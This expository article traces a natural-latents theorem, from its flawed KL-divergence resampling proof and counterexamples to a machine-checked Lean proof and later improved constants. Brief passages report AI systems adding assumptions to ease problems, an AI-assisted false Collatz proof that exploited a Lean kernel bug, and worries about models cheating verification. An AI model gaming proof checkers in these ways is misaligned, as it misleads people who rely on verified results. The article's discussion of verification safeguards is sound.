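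A reader of Lorell's October post suggested a general reason for the failure. The theorem's assumptions bound averages under the original distribution, but its conclusion is about an average under the resampled one, where events that were very rare can be much more common. In the example, the combination X1 = 1 and Λ = 1 never occurs under the original distribution, so giving it zero probability in P[Λ|X1] adds no error. After resampling it does occur, and the prediction from X1 is poor in those cases.

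The theorem still fails if the new latent can be drawn from either observable. Drawing it from X1 works in this example because Λ depends only on X1, but neither choice works in a larger example made of two independent copies of this one. The second copy swaps the roles of X1 and X2, and the latent is the pair of latents from the two copies. Both original errors are then about δ bits, and drawing the new latent from either observable increases one of them by a factor that grows with log(1/δ).

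### The unbounded family

Wentworth and Lorell first showed that the ratio is unbounded by strengthening Gillen and Harwood's example. Harwood and Gillen credit Lorell with helping on this. The resulting family has eight probabilities, which depend on five parameters a, b, c, d and r. With a = 1/4, the following arrangement gives the limit that they reported:

| (X1,X2) | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
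| (0,0) | a | a |
| (1,0) | rb | b |
| (0,1) | c | c |
| (1,1) | d | c |

Here b = 10c, and d takes up the remaining probability, which is nearly 1/2. As c approaches zero with r fixed, the terms that contain ln(1/c) dominate all the errors. They add up to (b + c) ln(1/c) = 11c ln(1/c) for the two original redundancy errors together. For the error after resampling, they come to half the probability of the second row times ln(1/c), or 5(r+1)c ln(1/c). The ratio therefore approaches

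5(r+1)/11.

Since r can be arbitrarily large, no constant works in place of nine. This ratio divides by the sum of the original errors, whereas the theorem's ratio divides by their maximum. The sum is at least as large as the maximum, so the theorem's ratio is at least as large as this one.

The ratio approaches its limit very slowly. The comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that uses this family sets r = 20 million and c = 10⁻⁹¹. The limit for that r is about nine million, but the ratio is only about 137. At these settings the probabilities b and c hardly matter, and the family behaves like the three-cell example with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁸³.

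Neither family is a good natural latent. When Λ = 0, the observables may both be 0 or both be 1, so they still share a good deal of information, and the mediation error is about 0.69 bits. These examples refute the resampling theorem, which places no condition on mediation error, but not the conversion theorem, which also requires that error to be small.

### Why 9.77 and 3.39 describe the same example

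The conversion proof would still have worked if the theorem held, with the same constant, for latents that also mediate well. Gillen and Harwood had an example that counted against this, with a ratio above 9.77 even when the mediation error was included, but when one of the theorem's authors tried the same parameters, he or she got about 3.4.

Both numbers were right. Gillen and Harwood had divided the error after resampling by the largest of the three original errors, which gives 9.77, and the author had divided it by their sum, which gives 3.39. The sum is therefore 9.77/3.39, or about 2.9, times the largest error. It could be at most three times the largest, so the three original errors must be nearly equal.

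Comparing the example with the published factor of nine requires the maximum error, because the theorem and the conversion proof both assume that each error is at most ε. The example therefore shows that this factor fails even for latents that satisfy all three conditions to within ε. It also contradicted the authors' numerical searches, which had suggested a ratio of about 1 when the mediation error was included, although those searches used the sum of the errors.

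The original post contained a similar confusion. Wentworth and Lorell had plotted the largest error they could find after resampling against the sum of the two original redundancy errors. At its steepest, the curve had a ratio of about 0.02/0.005, or 4. They compared this with a proved limit of 9/2, which follows from a bound of nine times the maximum only when the two errors are equal. In the solutions with a ratio near four, one error was five to ten times the other, so the maximum was nearly the whole sum. They noticed this imbalance and took it as a sign that the true factor was about four.

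### From numerical noise to a counterexample

Harwood and Gillen found the flaw unintentionally. They had started a project with Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, to get experience with proofs about natural latents. They had planned to try for the $500 bounty, but it closed just before the project began, so they decided to work through the published proof, understand each step, and try to improve the factor of nine.

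They checked the argument carefully and felt confident about every step. Before trying to prove a smaller factor, they wanted numerical evidence that one would hold, so they searched for the distributions that maximized the ratio. They found ratios that the theorem ruled out.

In a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen said he was "totally convinced it was a numerical error". He spent a full day trying to trace the error in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar cases, with nearly all the probability on a single outcome, in their own searches and had also attributed them to numerical error.

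Suspecting numerical error was reasonable, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and the counterexamples combine very small probabilities with very large ones. In the two-outcome example with z = 10⁻¹⁷, a program rounds both 1 − 0.9z and 1 − 0.1z to exactly 1, so it loses the second term of the KL divergence and returns 1.98z instead of 1.18z. A search for large ratios tends to find places where such rounding inflates the result, so an impossible ratio in that region is usually a sign of bad arithmetic. In this case, the true ratios in the region were also too large.

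To settle the question, they recalculated the errors with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that can compute to any chosen precision. The violation remained, so they knew the counterexample was real and some step of the proof had to be wrong. They went back through the proof until they found the invalid approximation. By then they had worked on the proof for about 20 hours, and they spent the next several days understanding and verifying the flaw.

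SymPy also had a fault. Gillen reported that it sometimes reduced its precision without warning, which had caused non-trivial errors in a couple of his KL divergences. This happened rarely, but he knew of no sure way to avoid it, and the pair later switched to Mathematica. The case against the theorem doesn't depend on either program, because the limit of the eight-cell family and the three-cell example are both short calculations.

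### How Wentworth and Lorell responded

Gillen posted the report as a comment on the theorem, linked to the code, and said that he and Harwood would spend the next seven weeks looking for a looser bound. Wentworth set aside the day to check the report and posted updates as he went.

Gillen had pointed to a third-order term, ((√Q − √P)/√P)³/3, that stays constant as z falls. In his first update, Wentworth objected that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the full term does go to zero. He concluded that the problem was not obviously fatal, though the step needed more careful accounting. His observation is correct, but it does not fix the proof, because the theorem is about a ratio of errors and the term that the proof keeps goes to zero just as fast as the terms it drops.

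By the second update, after looking at the code and reworking the algebra, he and Lorell were more convinced that the flaw was real. They identified the missing condition themselves. The approximation holds when Q/P is close to 1, which the scaling construction does not ensure. The next update presented the unbounded family. Gillen and Harwood had tried and failed to reduce that kind of counterexample to a simple expression, and one of them replied that the result ruled out even a looser bound under the theorem's assumptions.

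Wentworth and Lorell then began to question whether KL divergence was the right way to measure a latent's errors. They were more than 80 percent confident that they were facing "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they had written that they expected the conversion theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents, and that they intended to largely abandon the stochastic kind.

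Because of the flaw, the conversion proof no longer establishes its bounds on redundancy and mediation. The flaw does not affect the 2023 fundamental theorem or its deterministic form. Alice's resampling in the 2023 theorem uses both observables, so it adds no error.

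## What was established while the theorem had no proof?

The conversion theorem had no accepted proof for about ten months, from mid-October 2025 to 11 August 2026. In that time Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker relative of the failed resampling theorem, Harwood and Gillen nearly settled the simplest case of the conversion theorem, and nobody found a counterexample to the conversion theorem.

### A different measure of error

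Resampling could multiply an error by any factor because KL divergence has no upper limit. One response was to keep the theory and replace KL divergence with another measure of error.

In their updates below *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell first suggested summing out the latent before comparing distributions. If Q is the factorised distribution for some diagram, the new error would be

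D( P[X] ‖ Σ Q[X,λ] )

in place of D(P[X,Λ] ‖ Q[X,Λ]), with the sum running over the values of the latent. Errors would then concern only predictions about observables, and two agents could compare them without reference to anything inside either model.

Harwood and Gillen asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial, and it does. For redundancy, Q is P[X] P[Λ|X1]. Summing Q over Λ gives P[X], so every latent has zero error. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form doesn't work for redundancy.

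Another commenter objected that the new mediation error can be small when the old one is large. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Λ is their exclusive or. Given Λ, each bit determines the other, so the old error is one bit. But each bit is still a fair coin flip given Λ, so the factorised distribution, summed over Λ, is uniform over the four combinations. This matches P[X] exactly, so the new error is zero. The new error therefore leaves out the dependence that an agent needs to predict X2 from X1 after learning Λ.

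On 31 October, Lorell published a change from KL divergence to Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each of two distributions to their midpoint. It never exceeds one bit. Because its square root obeys the triangle inequality, the three-move argument from August works without the invalid approximation, again with a factor of nine. In the three-cell counterexample, the error under KL divergence grew by an unbounded factor, but the Jensen-Shannon error grows by a factor of only about 1.8, however rare the disagreement.

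This theorem does not repair the old one, because it measures errors with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. A small KL divergence guarantees a small Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the reverse is false. The diagram rules also depend on an exact split into one term per variable, which the Jensen-Shannon divergence lacks. Harwood and Gillen were not convinced that a change was necessary, partly because a week of searching had turned up no counterexample to the conversion theorem itself. Their later work continued to use the KL divergence.

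### Chainability

Wentworth and Lorell also looked for a weaker property of KL divergence that might be enough. Imposing a diagram on a distribution means replacing it with its factorised version. Their chainability conjecture stated that if one imposes a diagram on P and then imposes another on the result, the KL divergence from P to the final distribution is at most a constant times the sum of P's errors on the two diagrams.

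The first version imposed a redundancy diagram and then the mediation diagram, and a quick numerical test suggested that the constant could be 1. The hoped-for extension would cover any number of steps and any diagrams, but Lorell soon refuted the version for arbitrary diagrams numerically. The two cases that the conversion proof might use (two redundancy diagrams, or one redundancy diagram with mediation) still looked sound in the tests.

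The plan for a proof was geometric. Let f and g be the maps that impose the first and second diagrams. Suppose that some distance obeys the triangle inequality, and that neither map ever moves two distributions further apart. Then the distance from P to g(f(P)) is at most the distance from P to g(P) plus the distance from g(P) to g(f(P)). The second of these is at most the distance from P to f(P), because g does not move P and f(P) further apart. The distance from P to g(f(P)) is therefore at most the sum of the distances that f and g each move P.

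KL divergence is not such a distance, so they looked for one that agreed with it at P. After an exchange with a language model they found a proof for the two redundancy diagrams that needs no such distance. Define

Q = P[X] P[Λ|X1]

S = P[X] P[Λ|X2]

R = P[X] Q[Λ|X2], where Q[λ|x2] = Σ P[x1|x2] P[λ|x1].

Q imposes one redundancy diagram on P, S imposes the other, and R imposes first one and then the other. The theorem is

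D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The two terms on the right are the redundancy errors I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2).

The proof begins by comparing R with S. Both predict Λ from X2 alone, so

D(P‖R) − D(P‖S) = Σ P[x,λ] log( S[λ|x2] / R[λ|x2] ).

The logarithm depends only on x2 and λ, and P and S have the same joint distribution for these two variables. We can therefore take the average under S instead, which makes the right side D(S‖R). This gives an equation where the geometric plan had a triangle inequality:

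D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

It remains to show that D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). The log-sum inequality states that, for non-negative numbers a and b with matching indices,

Σ a log(a/b) ≥ (Σ a) log( Σ a / Σ b ).

Fix x2 and λ, and for each x1 let a = P[x1|x2] P[λ|x1,x2] and b = P[x1|x2] P[λ|x1]. Summing over x1 turns a into S[λ|x2] and b into R[λ|x2]. Multiplying both sides by P[x2] and summing over x2 and λ then gives D(P‖Q) on the left and D(S‖R) on the right, which completes the proof.

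The same inequality shows that imposing a redundancy diagram never increases the KL divergence between two distributions with the same P[X]. Alternating between the two diagrams k times therefore gives a distribution that differs from P by at most k times the larger redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped the theorem would help rescue the conversion proof. The obstacle is that the theorem averages over the original distribution, while the resampling theorem needed an average over the resampled one. In the three-cell example, the observables disagree with a small probability δ. The new latent is drawn from P[Λ|X2], so its joint distribution with the observables is S. Let T be the distribution obtained by imposing the other redundancy diagram on S. Chainability, with X1 and X2 swapped, bounds D(P‖T), but the new latent's redundancy error is D(S‖T).

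| Quantity | Value as a multiple of δ | For δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Larger original redundancy error | about 1 | 1.0 |
| D(P‖T), bounded by chainability | about 0.72 | 0.72 |
| D(S‖T), needed for the conversion proof | about ½ log₂(1/δ) − 0.28 | 9.7 |

The gap comes from cases where X1 and the latent are both 1, which occur under S but not under P. The conversion proof also needed a bound on the new latent's mediation error. The surviving conjecture for redundancy with mediation had only numerical support.

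### Bounds from simple latents

Harwood and Gillen worked on the conversion theorem without using resampling. They asked how bad the best deterministic latent can be, and whether a stochastic latent can do much better. Harwood published their first results in a short post, and a fuller account, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, followed on 8 January 2026.

Any function f of the two observables, even one that needs both, satisfies

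H(f|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1) and H(f|X2) ≤ H(X1|X2).

The first bound holds because X1 and X2 together determine f, so given X1, f can't be more uncertain than X2. Harwood derives it by expanding H(f,X2|X1) in both orders with the chain rule.

A constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 are always available, and their only non-zero deterministic errors are I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) respectively. Some deterministic latent therefore always has a largest error of at most

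min{ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) }.

The constant does well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy does well when they nearly determine each other.

This bound does not involve the stochastic latent. To prove the conversion theorem with it, Harwood and Gillen also needed to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least 1/n times the same minimum, for some fixed n. They assumed that all three stochastic errors were smaller than this and looked for a contradiction, but found none.

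They also tried treating a stochastic latent as a mixture of deterministic ones. Take two bits that agree 90 percent of the time, and let the latent copy X1 or X2 at random without recording which. A copy of either bit has redundancy errors of 0 and 0.469 bits, so the average over the two copies is 0.235 bits for each redundancy condition. The mixture's error is smaller, at 0.186 bits for each. By Jensen's inequality, mixing never makes the redundancy errors larger than the average, but a proof needs to limit how much smaller they can get.

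Reverse Jensen inequalities provide limits of this kind. The ones that Harwood and Gillen tried led to bounds of the form ε_stoch ≥ k ε_det − c, with k and c positive. Dividing by ε_stoch gives

ε_det / ε_stoch ≤ (1/k)(1 + c/ε_stoch),

and the right side goes to infinity as the stochastic error goes to zero. That is the case in which a conversion theorem matters most. The method also left out mediation, whose error does not mix in the same way.

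### The shared-bits barrier

A comment on the January post showed that the desired lower bound is false in general. The counterexample is the pair of strings that share k bits and have k private bits each. All three quantities in the minimum equal k, which can be any size. But the shared string is an exact natural latent, so the best stochastic error is zero, and no positive fraction of k can be a lower bound for it. Harwood accepted the point.

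The example is consistent with the conversion theorem because the shared string is both a stochastic and a deterministic latent. However, it rules out any proof that uses only constants and complete copies of observables as latents. A general proof must be able to construct a latent that keeps only part of an observable.

This does not require long strings. Suppose X1 and X2 are both 0 half the time, and otherwise each is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. Whether they are 0 is an exact natural latent, yet the three quantities are 1, ½ and ½ bits. If each observable has only two values, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent or determine each other. The smallest of the three quantities is then zero, so the barrier does not arise, and the original strategy could still work for two-valued observables.

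### Searching for a counterexample

For each distribution P[X], the searches compared the lowest total that a numerical optimiser could find for the three stochastic errors with the lowest total for the three deterministic errors. A ratio that grew without limit across distributions would refute the conversion theorem.

When each observable and the latent had two values, the largest ratio Harwood and Gillen found was about 1.82. It occurred when each observable was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Other marginal distributions changed the curves without raising the ratio.

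For three-valued observables, they ran two nested searches. The outer one used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next distribution to try, and the inner one looked for the best latents of each kind. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, except for a few higher ones where the inner search had stopped at a poor local minimum. In total, the pair ran tens of hours of automated searches and did a good deal of manual exploration.

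These ratios compare sums of errors, whereas the bounty concerned the largest error. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε. A ratio of 1.82 would then guarantee a deterministic latent with no error above about 5.5ε, which would still have been better than the lost bound of 9ε.

The October failures gave good reason to distrust a search that finds no counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell's optimiser had put the worst ratio for resampling at about 4, but the ratio has no upper limit. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a search restricted to disagreements more common than one in a thousand would have found no ratio above 4.7 in the three-cell family, and a bound of nine would have looked safe.

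Local minima are a further problem, and their number grows quickly as the observables take more values. If the optimiser misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high and someone is likely to investigate, but if it misses the best stochastic latent, the ratio comes out too low and a counterexample can go unnoticed. The result for three values shows signs of this. The search found a maximum of 1.79, below the 1.82 already found with two values. A three-valued observable can have a value with probability zero, so the true maximum for three values must be at least as high as for two, and the search had not reached it.

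Harwood and Gillen called their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture. Besides the searches, they cited its truth in the exact case and its apparent truth under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Their description seems fair for the claim that some constant exists, but the evidence for any particular value was weaker. A later formal proof showed that the constant is at least 1.948, which is higher than every ratio these searches had found.

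### Two bits with even marginals

The case behind the figure of 1.82 is simple enough to solve almost completely. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability q, and let h(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The total deterministic error is 1 − h(q) for a constant latent and h(q) for a latent that copies either bit.

No other function of the two bits does better. The joint table has two rows and two columns, and a function that isn't constant must take different values within at least two of these four lines. Each such line adds h(q)/2 to H(f|X1) + H(f|X2), so the total is at least h(q).

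For the stochastic side, Harwood and Gillen looked at the optimiser's solutions and noticed a pattern. When the bits disagree, the best latent is a fair coin flip. When they agree, it equals their common value with some probability t. The three stochastic errors then add up to

4h( (1−q)t + q/2 ) − 3(1−q)h(t) − 3q − h(q).

At t = ½ the latent is pure noise, and the expression reduces to 1 − h(q), the same as for a constant latent. Moving t slightly away from ½ lowers the total only if the bits agree more than three quarters of the time. Below that level, noise is the best latent of this form, and the stochastic and deterministic totals are equal. Above it, Mathematica gave the best t as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial whose coefficients depend on how often the bits agree.

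| q | Constant | Copy | Best latent of this form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |

The ratio peaks at 1.81792, where q is about 0.110 and the constant and the copies tie, each with a total error of half a bit. The best stochastic latent there matches the common value about 95 percent of the time. It has a mediation error of about 0.07 bits and two redundancy errors of about 0.10 bits each, so its error is spread over all three conditions, while the error of a constant or a copy is all in one.

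To check the solution, they calculated the second derivatives of the total error with respect to all the latent's probabilities. Every small change to the latent increased the error, so the solution is a local minimum. They believed it was also the global minimum but had not ruled out a better latent elsewhere, so they called the result almost a proof. They also gave the latent only two values, although an optimal latent for a two-by-two table might need more than two, but never more than four.

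The ratio is at least 1.82, and a better stochastic latent would raise it. The explicit latent and the argument about rows and columns together prove that no constant below 1.81 can work in a conversion theorem for sums of errors. There was still no upper limit even for this one family, and the pair reported no good leads on a general method.

### The Gaussian case

Another line of work, from mid-2026, supplied an exact formula for the redundancy errors. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives a sum rule that holds for every distribution:

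I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

It follows from expanding I(Λ;X) and I(Λ,X1;X2) with the chain rule and adding the results. So for a given mediation error, the latent that carries the least information about X has the smallest total redundancy error.

If two bits disagree 10 percent of the time, they share 0.531 bits of information, while the simplest exact mediator carries 0.873 bits about them, according to *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*. By the sum rule, the redundancy errors of every exact mediator add up to at least 0.342 bits. Allowing a little mediation error lowers the total error for all three conditions to about 0.269 bits.

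The remaining difficulty is to calculate the least information that a latent can carry when it leaves a given amount of dependence unexplained. No general formula is known, but one exists for jointly Gaussian variables, whose distribution depends only on their means and covariances. Let the observables have correlation ρ, and let r be the correlation that remains once the latent is known. The smallest possible redundancy error for each observable is then

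½ log₂( (1+ρ)/(1+r) ),

and the mediation error is −½ log₂(1−r²). If ρ is close to 1, the best balance between them is at r = ½, where both are about 0.21 bits. Strongly correlated Gaussian observables therefore have no stochastic natural latent with all its errors much below a fifth of a bit, unless the correlation is perfect.

*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, the first post in the same series, claims that this trade-off settles the bounty question for Gaussian observables, with deterministic errors at most a constant factor larger than the stochastic ones. The series left the proof for a later post, but the claim is plausible. For weak correlations, a constant latent does nearly as well as the best stochastic one. For strong correlations, rounding X1 to steps about as wide as its typical distance from X2 keeps every deterministic error below some fixed number of bits, and the stochastic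 errors cannot fall far below a fifth of a bit.

The same reasoning does not extend to observables that nearly split into separate blocks, such as two strings whose shared bits occasionally differ. In such cases, the stochastic errors can approach zero while the observables still share many bits, so a fixed deterministic error is not good enough. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* identifies such distributions as the remaining hard case, which Gaussian methods provably cannot handle.

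## What does the machine-checked proof of 2026 establish?

The 2026 proof establishes the conversion theorem for all observables with finitely many values, though with a much larger constant than anyone thinks is necessary. David Lorell announced it on 11 August 2026. He and Wentworth had been unable to repair the 2025 proof, according to a note now at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Lorell had then spent roughly a month trying ways to get language models to write formal proofs in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof.

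The theorem applies to any joint distribution of X1 and X2 over finitely many values. For each such distribution there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ],

with C = 1771. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ. If some stochastic latent has a total error of a millionth of a bit, for example, then some deterministic latent has a total error below 0.0018 bits. This is true whether each observable has two possible values or a trillion.

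The hard part is proving that one C works for every distribution. For a single distribution with no exact natural latent, the lowest possible stochastic total is above zero, so the inequality holds for any large enough C. Only a fixed C rules out a family of distributions in which the ratio of deterministic to stochastic error grows without limit, as happened with the resampling theorem. Using one Γ against every Λ adds no difficulty, because finite observables have only finitely many functions and Γ can be the one with the lowest total.

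Lorell's theorem does not require positive probabilities, so it covers the shared-bit example and every other distribution with exact blocks. It also covers observables that nearly split into blocks, which Gaussian methods could not handle. Gaussian observables have infinitely many values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But if I(X1;X2) is finite, one can round the observables finely enough to change the errors by as little as one likes, then apply the theorem to the rounded values.

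### Why 1771 and 9 are not directly comparable

The 2025 proof claimed deterministic errors of 0, 9ε and 9ε, where ε was a limit on each stochastic error separately. The new theorem instead compares the total deterministic error with the total stochastic error.

By the same conversion as for the ratios from the numerical searches, the new theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with no error above 3 × 1771ε = 5313ε, where ε is the largest stochastic error. The old claim's bound was 9ε, and the new theorem would need C = 3 to match it. In terms of total error, the old claim would have given a deterministic total of 18ε. Since ε is at most the stochastic total, this corresponds to C = 18, compared with 1771 in the new theorem.

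Lorell described the new statement as stronger than the one he had originally aimed for. The two forms are equivalent as to whether some constant exists, because the sum of the three errors is between one and three times the largest. The new theorem is also weaker in one respect. Under the old claim, X1 would determine the latent exactly, but now it may take both observables to determine Γ exactly, though each alone nearly determines it.

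### What Lean checks and what people must check

A formal theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel accepts the proof only if it derives exactly that statement from its axioms. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how ugly it is, so language models can try anything that might work. But the kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one its author intended.

People must therefore check for themselves that the proof has no unfinished steps, which Lean allows an author to mark with the word "sorry", and that it adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. Both checks are easy to automate. They must also check that the formal statement and every definition it relies on match the intended theorem, which is harder.

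A wrong definition can go unnoticed in a formal proof. For example, Lean's mathematical library sets both log 0 and division by zero to 0. If someone defines KL divergence as a plain sum of P log(P/Q), an outcome that is possible under P but impossible under Q contributes 0, when it should make the divergence infinite. A formal theorem about errors defined this way could be true but worthless. The errors in the conversion theorem avoid this problem because each factorised distribution, such as P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], is positive wherever the true distribution is.

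The order of the quantifiers also matters, because a formal statement that let C depend on the distribution would look almost the same but contain little beyond the exact case. An explicit value for C, such as 1771, rules out this mistake.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, the formal statement is already correct and an AI only has to find a proof that compiles. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole mathematical text faithfully, including its arguments. They warn that success at the first task does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct, because the AI may have proved the theorem in another way or changed the meaning of a step. For example, they found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one.

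This objection mostly does not apply to Lorell's theorem, because he published no written proof for the Lean files to misrepresent. The risk is mostly in the theorem's statement and definitions, which are short enough for a person to read.

The kernel can also have bugs, and someone found a serious one just before Lorell's announcement. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, on 25 July. The kernel had accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which implies every statement. The kernel had skipped a check on some parameters in the definitions of data types. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

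The Collatz file had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in it. A second checker is still useful, since the file had to exploit two different bugs to pass both, but de Moura advises anyone who uses a second checker to keep both programs up to date. Only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal front end, could trigger the kernel bug. A proof about entropies doesn't need such code, and a reader can search the source for it.

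### How readers checked the proof

The best evidence that Lorell proved the right theorem came from a reader who had formalised the same conjecture without AI before the announcement. The reader derived this independent version from Lorell's files with a small amount of connecting code. If a hidden assumption or faulty definition had weakened Lorell's statement, the derivation should have failed, unless the reader had made a matching mistake.

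The reader then ran the result through Comparator, a tool by Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, recommended it for cases where one person sets a theorem and another person or an AI supplies the proof, though he called the version available at the time a beta at best. The user supplies a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem without a real proof, a "solution" file, which contains the same theorem with one, and a list of the axioms that the solution may use.

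According to Lean's documentation, a successful Comparator run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. This holds only if the user trusts the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling a hostile file could tamper with the system. The kernel must also be correct, so Comparator would not catch a proof that exploited an unknown kernel bug unless the user had turned on the optional second check with nanoda and nanoda did not accept the proof.

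With an independently written challenge file, it no longer matters where Lorell's proof came from. The reader pointed out that this removed the need to trust any AI output. Accepting the proof still requires trust in the reader's own formal statement, Comparator and the kernel.

A second reader went through Lorell's main statement and the definitions behind it and thought they were expressed correctly. Another had a team of AI models, Sol and Opus, look for exploits and compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and they reported no problems. One commenter doubted the value of such a review, because reading text written by a model inclined to cheat might make the reviewing model inclined to cheat too. This concern hardly affects the independent formalisation, which a person wrote before seeing the proof.

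The worry about statements was reasonable, because the reader who wrote the independent version had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a problem easier. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a wager that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours of expert attention to find. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

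Another reader's experience shows what formalisation added. This reader had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to prove the conversion theorem, and the model reported a similar result with a large constant. The reader didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. Over another week the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader gave up without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

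### From 1771 to 96

Lorell expected the constant, 1771, to fall quickly and did not try to explain where the number came from. His numerical experiments suggested that the true value was about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen had found for two bits. His first priority was to prove a bound between 2 and 5.

A contributor, evidently the GitHub user satchlj, made the first improvement by using Claude Fable to lower the constant from 1771 to 698. Another user had Claude Opus 5 review the change. The model rebuilt the project from a clean copy and confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms. It also found that the new constant appeared in just one theorem. The two main theorems that other projects would import still had 1771.

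A later contribution reduced the constant to 96, the latest value reported in the discussion of the proof. These improvements need much less human checking than the original theorem did. When only the number in the statement changes, people don't need to check the definitions again, and Lean checks the proof.

One commenter suspected that 1.838 was too low and then produced a Lean proof, in satchlj's repository, that the constant is at least 1.948. A lower bound like this is usually easier to prove than an upper bound, which has to cover every distribution. The lower bound needs only one distribution, one stochastic latent with a small total error, and a proof that no deterministic latent does well enough.

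| Constant C | What it represents | Largest deterministic error if each stochastic error is at most ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Lorell's original bound | 5313ε |
| 698 | First improvement | 2094ε |
| 96 | Latest upper bound | 288ε |
| 3 | Value needed to recover the 2025 claim | 9ε |
| 1.948 | Proved lower bound on C | 5.84ε |

The last row shows the best guarantee this conversion from totals could give. That guarantee is better than 9ε, so nothing yet rules out recovering the bound that the 2025 proof failed to establish.

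The size of the constant matters in practice. In the earlier example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the stochastic latent is the coin's bias, and its total error is about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. But a constant latent has a total error of only about 3.9 bits, because its only error is I(X1;X2), the information the two batches share.

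Longer batches hardly help, because the information they share grows by only half a bit each time their length doubles. The batches would need more than 10⁵⁸ flips each before this guarantee improved on a constant latent. If C were close to 2, the guarantee would be about 2 bits, already better than the constant's 3.9 bits at 1,000 flips. The present theorem is therefore most informative when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with the information the observables share.

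### A stronger version that is false

The contributor who reduced the constant to 698 disliked the use of total errors, because a deterministic latent can then make up for a worse mediation error with a better redundancy error. They wanted to keep the mediation error no higher than the stochastic latent's and bound only the deterministic redundancy error in terms of the stochastic one.

Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which another user posted. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it that is wrong with probability q = 0.1. As before, the two bits share 0.531 bits of information, and each has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty given the other. The stochastic latent Λ reveals X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. An independent random draw determines which happens.

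All the dependence between the observables remains when Λ is blank and none remains when Λ reveals X1, so the mediation error is 0.99 × 0.531 = 0.5257 bits. Someone who knows X1 learns nothing about X2 from Λ, so one redundancy error is zero. For someone who knows X2, Λ has a 1 percent chance of removing the remaining uncertainty about X1, so the other redundancy error is 0.0047 bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Total error |
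|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |
| Λ, which reveals X1 1% of the time | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |

A constant latent has perfect redundancy, but its mediation error is 0.0053 bits above the limit set by Λ, so the proposed version excludes it. Every other function of the two bits has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, by the argument about rows and columns in the joint table. The allowed deterministic latent with the lowest redundancy error is the copy of X1, and its error is 100 times that of Λ. If Λ revealed X1 one time in a million, the ratio would be a million. No constant factor can make this version true, and the contributor accepted that it was false.

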